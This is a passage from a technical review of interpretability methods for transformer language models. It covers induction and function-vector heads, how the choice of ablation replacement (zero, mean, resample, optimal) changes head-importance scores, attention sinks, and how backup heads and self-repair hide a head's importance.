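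Olsson and colleagues also relied heavily on this measure in their case for large models. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads appeared and the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. This happened in every model with more than one layer. Olsson and colleagues called the evidence for large models correlational and warned that something else could have caused both changes.

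They also looked at which predictions changed during this period, using the opening of a Harry Potter book. The model became better at finishing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Most of the large changes involved repeated tokens, as we would expect if the score mainly measured the model learning to copy.

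The reversal gets weaker as models get larger. The margin on token-loss difference was already shrinking by 7 billion parameters, so the two measures may disagree less about induction heads in much larger models, which Yin and Steinhardt didn't test.

### Evidence for induction heads from accuracy

The choice of measure can't explain all the earlier results. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly in two fairly large models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They scored heads by attention on repeated random tokens, nearly the same method Yin and Steinhardt used, and removed the top 1% or 3%. For comparison, they removed random heads from the same layers.

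Some of their tasks used made-up labels. In one, the model had to answer "Foo" if a string of letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. The table gives accuracy in per cent when they intervened on 1% of heads, about ten in Llama 3 8B. The prompts had ten examples, or 20 for the task with four labels.

| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
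|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repeated letter pairs | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, word categories, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, word categories, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2 20B, repeated letter pairs | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |

For ordinary language tasks, the measure was how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama 3 8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

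Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these to heads that score high on both scales, because in their larger models, removing induction heads no longer did extra damage once they used exclusion. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the seven models where the top 2% sets don't overlap, exclusion hardly changes which heads are removed until the total passes 2%, yet Crosbie and Shutova found large effects at 1% in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. For correlated heads to explain this, those two models would need more overlap than most of the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt tested, which included neither.

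The column for blocked attention doesn't show which of the two mechanisms the model was using. For this test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In the letter tasks, these were the labels, colons and line breaks. Accuracy fell almost as much as when they removed the heads, so the heads clearly needed to read these positions. But Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable both mechanisms.

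The two studies also replaced the outputs of removed heads differently. Crosbie and Shutova used average outputs from ordinary sentences, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used averages from the task prompts, which may preserve some information about the prompt format. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, because Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with other replacements.

A difference in tasks seems at least as likely an explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the correct label usually appears among the examples, so a head could supply the answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Copying can't supply an answer such as "Cairo" when the prompt doesn't contain it.

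### What small models explain

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only in models with six layers or fewer. In the smallest models, which had attention heads but no MLP blocks, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. They extrapolated that the same might hold in large models, but warned that large models can behave very differently.

Few-shot accuracy partly supports the warning. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing induction heads affected accuracy about as much as removing function-vector heads, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. Function-vector scores were also very low in the 70-million-parameter model, so it may have been too small to develop function-vector heads. Scale therefore explains why a conclusion from tiny models didn't carry over to larger ones, but not why two measures disagree within a single larger model.

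Olsson and colleagues' other argument for large models was that some individual heads in their 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences but also helped with translation or with matching abstract patterns. They took this as a sign that induction heads do more than literal copying. The later work suggests another reading, in which some heads perform both literal copying and a more abstract function, and the abstract function matters more for few-shot tasks.

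### Which task the accuracy comes from

Later studies suggest that the split between two kinds of head is too simple. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which carry the meaning of a whole word. Removing the token induction heads from Llama 2 7B destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate and find synonyms. Removing the concept induction heads had the opposite effect. The difference between the two kinds was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

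Function-vector heads seem to have a different role from concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from one translation prompt into another. Copying from concept induction heads changed which word the model translated, while copying from function-vector heads changed the language it translated into. Translation needs both kinds of head, so a researcher who tests only one kind may wrongly conclude that it explains the whole ability.

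Removing 32 token induction heads also made Llama 2 7B paraphrase a sentence it should have repeated word for word. Next-token loss on the original wording would presumably rise sharply, even though the paraphrase kept most of the meaning.

Researchers also disagree about the boundaries of these groups. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads", which work with abstract variables, and finds that their outputs can be treated as function vectors. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) divides the candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into writers, which support the correct answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. Removing both kinds together would make the writers look less important than they are.

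### Training a model to copy less

All these experiments removed heads from finished models, so they can't show whether the models needed induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and no function-vector head became an induction head. They speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

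Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training two models from scratch, with a billion parameters each. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they left a token out of the training loss whenever the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of all tokens, which shows how much of ordinary text a model can predict by copying.

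The second model had only one head with an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the first, and was much worse at repeating random tokens. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected this ability, so the cause was the kind of token left out. The table shows accuracy in per cent with five examples per prompt.

| Task | Usual training | Less copying |
|---|---|---|
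| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same 34 tasks, with no example sharing the correct answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Classify sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Classify sentiment, with no example sharing the correct answer | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The second model was far worse at picking an answer out of the prompt, but on average it was about as good at producing answers that weren't in the prompt. Both models learned to produce such answers at around the same time in training. This ability therefore doesn't seem to require a burst of induction heads, though the weaker induction that remained may have helped. Function-vector heads still developed in the second model and mattered for its accuracy. Both models are small and have low scores, and the main comparison uses one training run of each.

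The sentiment rows show that copying can raise few-shot accuracy too. The normally trained model did well when some examples had the correct label, and almost always failed when none did. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier division of few-shot learning into recognising the possible labels and learning which inputs go with which labels. A model can partly succeed just by recognising the labels, so a researcher who uses accuracy should check what happens when the prompt no longer contains the answer.

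The token-loss difference was misleading for the second model, which appeared to get worse during training even as it learned to do the 34 tasks. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The usual model's sudden jump disappeared, as did its advantage over the second model. Restricting the texts was enough to correct the comparison between models, but Şahin and colleagues didn't use the corrected score to rank heads.

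## Choosing what replaces a removed head

When a researcher removes a head, later components still read the residual stream, so something must replace the head's output. The usual choice is zero. But if the head's output is normally far from zero, this can disrupt later components and raise the loss for reasons unrelated to any information the head carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information about the text, and spoofing, which is the harm the replacement itself does. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the text as a different one or puts the model into a state that no training text produced.

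### Four replacements

If h(x) is a head's output on text x, the main options are:

| Method | What replaces h(x) | What the rise in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The cost of deleting the head and changing nothing else |
| Mean ablation | μ, the average of h over a dataset | Whether the model needs the output to vary from text to text |
| Resample ablation | h(x′), where x′ is another text picked at random | Whether the model needs the output to match this text |
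| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant vector that gives the lowest average loss | The cost of losing the head's information about the text |

Zero ablation suits an engineer who intends to delete the head, but it carries the greatest risk of spoofing, because zero may be far from anything the head normally outputs.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain mean ablation by splitting the output into its average and a part that depends on the text:

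h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average on a given input, δ(x). Mean ablation removes only δ(x), but the average can still be a value the head never writes, such as 0 for a head that always writes either +1 or −1.

The result also depends on which texts go into the average. Suppose a head only signals that the prompt is about antonyms. Its output hardly varies across a dataset of antonym prompts, so replacing it with the average preserves the signal and the head looks useless. This is a concern for function-vector heads, since Todd and colleagues used such averages to convey a task to the model.

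Resample ablation uses only outputs that the head produces, but those outputs carry information about the wrong text. If a head carries a city's name, the model gets another city's name, which may be worse than getting none. Counterfactual ablation reduces this problem by taking x′ from a matched prompt, but someone has to write those prompts, and avoiding that work was a main reason for using next-token loss.

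Optimal ablation must fit its constant to data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the constant at the average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps to lower the next-token loss. No other replacement that ignores the text can achieve a lower loss on the data used for fitting, because zero and the average are themselves constants and resampling amounts to picking a constant at random.

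Fitting a constant takes far more compute than averaging, and when a researcher removes several heads together, the best constant for each depends on the others. A constant fitted to the true next tokens can also act as a little extra training, and might even bring the loss below the intact model's. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring how far the ablated model's predictions move from the intact model's.

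### A worked example with two heads

Suppose a model has to choose between "Rome" and "Paris", and each is right for half the prompts. Head B writes +1 on prompts about Rome and −1 on prompts about Paris, which adds 1 to the right answer's lead. Head A writes 3.9 or 4.1, and the difference has nothing to do with the city. A later neuron reads A's output and outputs max(0, 3 − A), which counts against the right answer. The right answer's lead, in logits, is

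lead = 1 + 1 (from head B) − max(0, 3 − A)

In the intact model, the neuron outputs zero, the lead is 2, and the loss is log(1 + e^−2) = 0.13 nats. Setting A to zero makes the neuron output 3. The lead falls to −1, so the model gives the wrong city a higher probability than the right one, and the loss rises to 1.31. Setting A to its average of 4 changes nothing.

B's average output is zero, so replacing its output with zero or with the average reduces the lead to 1 either way. Resampling B gives the right city half the time, for a lead of 2, and the wrong city half the time, for a lead of 0.

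| Replacement | Loss with head A replaced | Loss with head B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Zero | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Output from a random prompt | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Best constant | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Head A matters about six times as much as head B under zero ablation, but it doesn't matter at all under any other method. Both results are correct, because the model needs a number near 4 but doesn't need a head to compute it. An engineer could delete A and store the 4 as a fixed bias. Someone studying how the model distinguishes Rome from Paris can ignore A, even though it ranks first under zero ablation.

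### Attention sinks

Heads like A probably exist, because many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something. Researchers call a token that soaks up this spare attention an attention sink. If v_j is the vector that a head would copy from position j, we can separate the first token's share of the output:

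head output at position i = a_i1 · v_1 + Σ_{j>1} a_ij · v_j

The effect of zero ablation on such a head depends on v_1. If v_1 is close to zero, a head that attends mostly to the first token writes almost nothing, so zero and mean ablation should give similar results. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as a built-in gate, since the head multiplies what it copies from other tokens by 1 − a_i1. With 95% of its attention on the first token, the head writes at a twentieth of full strength.

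If v_1 is not close to zero, the head adds nearly the same vector everywhere, as head A does. The first position can attend only to itself, so v_1 is identical in all texts that open with the same start marker, and only the weight on it varies. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed that models use sinks to supply bias terms that their attention layers lack. A GPT-2 model trained with explicit bias terms did not develop massive activations, the few very large values that normally appear in the residual stream at sink tokens.

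These values show how far zero and the average can diverge. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them either to zero or to their average on other texts, and measured perplexity on WikiText:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
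| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The Llama models cannot work without these numbers, but the numbers carry essentially no information about the text. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models depend on them. The researchers changed values in the residual stream rather than the outputs of heads, so zeroing a single sink head probably has a much smaller effect.

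A head's output is often negligible. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed more than 12% of heads, averaged over 14 models, while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. They chose the heads afresh for each input, so this doesn't mean that an engineer could permanently delete 12%. The best way to identify inactive heads was to compare the size of each head's output with that of others in its layer. Using attention to the first token missed many of them, since a head can also output almost nothing by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

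Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, likewise found that zeroing any one head with strong first-token attention barely changed MMLU accuracy in three models. When they pruned 25% of Llama 3.1 8B by this criterion, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. They set the outputs to zero without any correction, so the loss of the heads' constant average outputs may explain part of the rise. They didn't test this by adding the averages back.

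Sink heads are not always safe to remove. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) reports removing two heads, one at a time, from a model that handles video, audio and text. Each head put about 76% to 78% of its attention on sinks, but removing one improved the overall score by 1.36% and removing the other lowered it by 3.91%. We therefore can't tell from a head's attention pattern alone whether zeroing it is safe.

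### States the model never meets

Even a replacement that is natural for the head may be unnatural for the model as a whole. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Resampling one head and leaving the others alone mixes states in the same way.

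Moving a model's states out of their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then be wrong for reasons unrelated to the head's normal role, or right through a pathway that the intact model never uses. The same researchers showed that several common interventions move states out of the normal range, but this alone doesn't invalidate findings based on those interventions. To test ways of detecting the pernicious cases, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modified real models to include pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts, so researchers can tell when an intervention has activated one.

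A researcher can at least measure how much an intervention changes the model's activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 changed the length of the residual-stream vector by no more than about 10%, similar to the natural variation between prompts. Interventions at the next position changed the vector about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. If the interventions were only causing general disruption, they would presumably have affected stated confidence at both positions.

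Another check is to compare the results with those from a method that leaves the model's internals alone. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of blocking attention to individual sentences of a model's reasoning with the effects of regenerating the text without each sentence. The average rank correlation was only 0.20, though the two methods measure partly different things.

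Some of the disruption from removing a head comes from changes in where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) avoids this by recording all attention weights in a normal run and reusing them when a head is set to zero. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as in the normal run, although what they copy can still change. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation.

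### Closed and half-open gates

A gate can mix a head's output with any of these replacements. Li and Janson write the mixture as

gated output = α · h(x) + (1 − α) · a

where α is the gate value and a is the replacement. A gate that simply multiplies the head's output, as in causal head gating, is the case a = 0. Closing it is zero ablation, so such a gate may stay open only to preserve a constant. With a = μ, closing the gate would be mean ablation instead.

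Setting a multiplicative gate to 0.5 halves both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies with the text, but it doesn't usually do half the damage of closing the gate. In the worked example, lowering the gate on head A to 0.77 has no effect. At 0.5 the loss is 0.31, about a sixth of the way from the intact loss to the loss with the gate closed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as points on one axis, and found that later components respond roughly in proportion within the normal range but not far beyond it.

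The gate also changes the strength of everything else in the input to later components. In most current models, each attention layer and MLP block rescales its input vector to a standard length. Suppose that vector consists of 4 units from a head's constant and 3 units of other content at right angles to it, for a length of 5. After rescaling to length 1, the other content has a strength of 3/5 = 0.6. This rises to 0.83 when the gate is half open and to 1 when it is closed.

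Park and colleagues tried both zeroing and halving a group of heads in Qwen3 8B, with the model's thinking mode off. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model scored 30.0% intact, 36.6% with the heads at zero and 20.0% with them at half strength. With only 30 problems, chance could explain much of this. On AIME 2025, halving gave the best score of the three. In neither year does the score seem to change steadily as the heads go from full strength to zero.

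### Results that depend on the replacement

Li and Janson tested the methods in GPT-2 small on sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". They ranked all heads and MLP blocks with each method and compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which used matched prompts with different names. The last column shows how much of each method's damage remains, for the median component, when the best constant replaces the component's output.

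| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage that remains with the best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

By Li and Janson's definition, spoofing therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation clearly gave the most unusual ranking, although counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard and these results cover only one task in one small model.

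Park and colleagues nevertheless chose zero ablation for their study of reasoning models. They wanted to compare two groups of heads, those that became active when a model learned to reason and those active only in the original model. In a pilot on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, they replaced five heads from each group with their averages. Accuracy on AMC, another maths competition, fell from about 60% to about 50% for both groups. They argued that a suitable average is hard to construct for open-ended maths because prompts differ widely in length, content and stage of reasoning.

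Zero ablation did separate the groups, but not consistently:

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Original-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On AMC, removing the original model's heads did more harm than removing the reasoning heads. A method that separates two groups of heads isn't necessarily better, since the groups may matter equally or differ only in the constants they add. The zeros in the last row suggest that the model had stopped producing usable answers, and mean ablation might have shown whether a missing constant was the cause. Park and colleagues treat their results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal.

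In other cases the replacement hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama 3.1 8B important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with their averages. On plain arithmetic the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points, and a general score fell by 1.0 point either way. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

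Running both zero and mean ablation takes little compute and helps show whether a head is supplying a constant. If zero ablation raises the loss sharply but mean ablation barely changes it, the head probably is.

### Does removing heads spread the attention of the rest?

Zeroing heads might also make the remaining ones attend differently. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) zeroed the weights of 30%, 50% or 70% of the heads in GPT-2. When they zeroed the 70% with the smallest query weights, average attention to the first token fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly, rose from 2.01 to 3.56 nats.

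These averages include the removed heads, however. A head with zero weights gives every token the same score, so its attention is uniform by construction, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka point out. It also has no effect, because the head's output is zero. We can check how much this explains by assuming that the remaining heads stay at 2.01 nats and that each removed head has an entropy of 4.27, a value chosen here to fit the data:

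| Heads removed | Measured average entropy | Predicted if the remaining heads don't change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 70% | 3.56 | 3.59 |

The removed heads can therefore explain nearly all of the apparent spreading. First-token attention fell slightly further than they can explain, since 30% of heads at 0.421 would alone contribute 0.126 to the average. Either the remaining heads attended to the first token less, or the removed heads had attended to it more than most. Separate figures for the remaining heads would show which.

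There is better evidence that the remaining heads' contributions change. When a model had to complete sentences with the right name, removing a random 30% of its heads made the heads that normally copy that name favour the wrong one on average. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of earlier heads that had supplied the copying heads with information.

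## Scoring heads one at a time when others can take over

The simplest way to rank heads is to remove each one alone and measure how much the loss rises. This works well if the heads contribute independently. But some heads do work that another head can also do, and later components partly make up for the removal of others. Heads of both kinds can get low scores even though the model relies on what they do.

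### Two scores for a single head

The most direct score is the rise in loss when head h is missing:

removal score of h = loss without h − loss of the intact model

This takes one run over the data per head, so about 1,000 runs for a model with 1,000 heads. Michel and colleagues introduced a cheaper score in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is off, and measured how sensitive the loss is to a small change in it:

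gradient score of h = average over texts of |∂loss / ∂ξ_h|, taken at ξ_h = 1

One forward and one backward pass per text give this derivative for all heads. Michel and colleagues then sorted the heads by score and removed them one by one. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines the score with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) removes the highest-scoring heads instead of the lowest, to find out which tasks they specialise in.

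The gradient only estimates the effect of removing a head, by assuming that the loss changes at the same rate from ξ = 1 to ξ = 0. In the earlier Rome and Paris example, setting head A to zero raised the loss by 1.18 nats, but turning it down slightly didn't change the loss, so its gradient score is zero.

The two scores also differ when a head helps on some texts and hurts on others. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats on half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. Its removal score is zero because the changes cancel. The gradient score takes the absolute value before averaging, so it would be about 0.3 if the estimate were accurate. The gradient score can therefore identify heads that a plain average would miss, but it doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts.

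### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose that heads A and B can both supply a piece of information, and that the model needs it only once:

| Heads present | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 2.5 |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the loss, so both have a removal score of zero. Removing both raises the loss by 2.0. The gradient can also miss this dependence. If the loss between these cases is 0.5 + 2(1 − ξ_A)(1 − ξ_B), for instance, its derivative with respect to ξ_A is −2(1 − ξ_B), which is zero when B is fully on (ξ_B = 1).

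Rescoring the heads after each deletion would stop an engineer from deleting both, because B's score jumps to 2.0 once A is gone. But the result still depends on which head is deleted first, so it doesn't show that only B matters.

The part of the joint effect that single scores miss is the interaction between the two heads:

interaction of A and B = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

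The interaction here is 2.0 − 0 − 0 = 2.0. If the model instead needed both heads, removing either one or both would raise the loss by 2.0. The interaction would then be −2.0, and the single-head scores would add up to twice the effect of removing both.

Testing every pair of heads is possible in a small model but soon takes a lot of compute as models grow. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and one with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Testing pairs would still miss a function that any one of three heads can perform, and 1,024 heads form about 178 million groups of three.

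### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a real case of this in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. They studied the name task that Li and Janson later used. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

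When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name. They found eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads mask the effect of removing the name movers. They used the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. On their prompts, the intact model had a margin of 2.57, so it gave the right name about 13 times the probability of the wrong one. Setting all three name movers to zero reduced the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, which still makes the right name about ten times as likely.

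The heads' direct contributions to the margin changed far more:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backup heads made up for less than half of what was lost. The other heads made up for slightly more, because their combined effect had been against the right name and that effect disappeared.

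Removing the three name movers one at a time lowered the margin by an average of 0.10, while their average direct contribution was 0.84. The effects of removing each of the eleven name movers and backups separately add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowered the margin by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum and the joint effect were about equal.

### Heads that suppress copying

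Two of the other 133 heads attend to a name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the stronger of the two, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), does on ordinary text.

Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again, because it has just appeared. Head L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues replaced the head with a version that could do only this, and it kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

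This also explains some of the recovery when researchers remove the name movers. L10H7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Without them, L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and stops pushing down the "Mary" logit. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery on this task.

Backup heads react in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are missing, they attend to the name more and raise its logit instead of lowering it. Both responses increase the margin, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the final output alone.

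Heads that suppress tokens also complicate rankings, because the sign of their score can depend on the text. On the name task, L10H7's direct contribution makes the right answer less likely, so the head looks harmful. On general text, it lowers the average loss by preventing mistaken repetition.

### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named one form the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They removed a layer of attention heads from Chinchilla 7B during factual recall and measured how later layers changed.

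After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token, and late MLP blocks, which normally lowered that token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could make the network less dependent on any one part. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but Chinchilla was trained without it and also shows backup behaviour, so dropout can't be necessary.

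McGrath and colleagues also gave two toy models in which removing a component has no effect, for different reasons. Suppose that a component writes x to the output:

- In erasure, a later component always writes −x. The two cancel, so the output is zero with or without the first component.
- In self-repair, a later component writes nothing while the first one works, but writes x itself when the first is missing. The output is always x.

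The removal score is zero both when a component's contribution never reached the output and when the model was using the component but another took over after its removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from layers and special prompts to single heads and general text. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

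self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model family tested, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

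Some of this recovery involves no other head or neuron. It comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often lowers this divisor from S to a smaller value S′. If no later component reacts, the change is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets over a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling typically makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values to get a stable average.

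Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the recovery to a few MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output, and cancel less when the head is missing. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often made up for over 10% of one head's direct contribution. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

They were still fairly optimistic about finding important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they may stay at the top of the ranking even if their scores are much too low, while heads near the cut-off could easily end up on the wrong side. They also had the impression that induction heads and the heads that record previous tokens get little self-repair. So the amount of repair probably differs between kinds of head, which would distort a ranking more than lowering every score equally.

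Gradients have the same problem, because the derivative of the loss includes the responses of later components. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, scaling the head down by 1% lowers the logit by 0.003, not 0.01. The small change therefore understates the head's contribution by the same share as removing the head would.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

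Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that matter more once others are missing. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
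4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4.

The score for a candidate u is therefore

score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

In the example with two interchangeable heads, we can measure effect size by the loss and put A in the primary set. B then scores 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. A head that does nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. A head whose removal always adds 1.0 to the loss scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, because its importance doesn't depend on A.

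Gong and colleagues measure the whole output instead of the loss. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i, and p_i is its probability in the intact model, the size of an effect is

size = Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ_i p_i v_i

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with more weight on likely tokens. It ignores any change that raises all logits equally, since that doesn't affect the probabilities. No step requires the correct answer, so the scoring itself needs no labels.

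The method also avoids testing combinations one by one. With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with any one, any two, or all three, making seven interactions in all. Gong and colleagues prove that the candidate's effect on the logits changes by exactly the sum of these seven when the primary set is removed. Measuring this change takes two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads and 48 prompts, it took six minutes on one GPU, compared with three minutes for removing each head once.

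### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues also prove that scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Suppose that the logits depend on a primary signal q and the output b of a backup head:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

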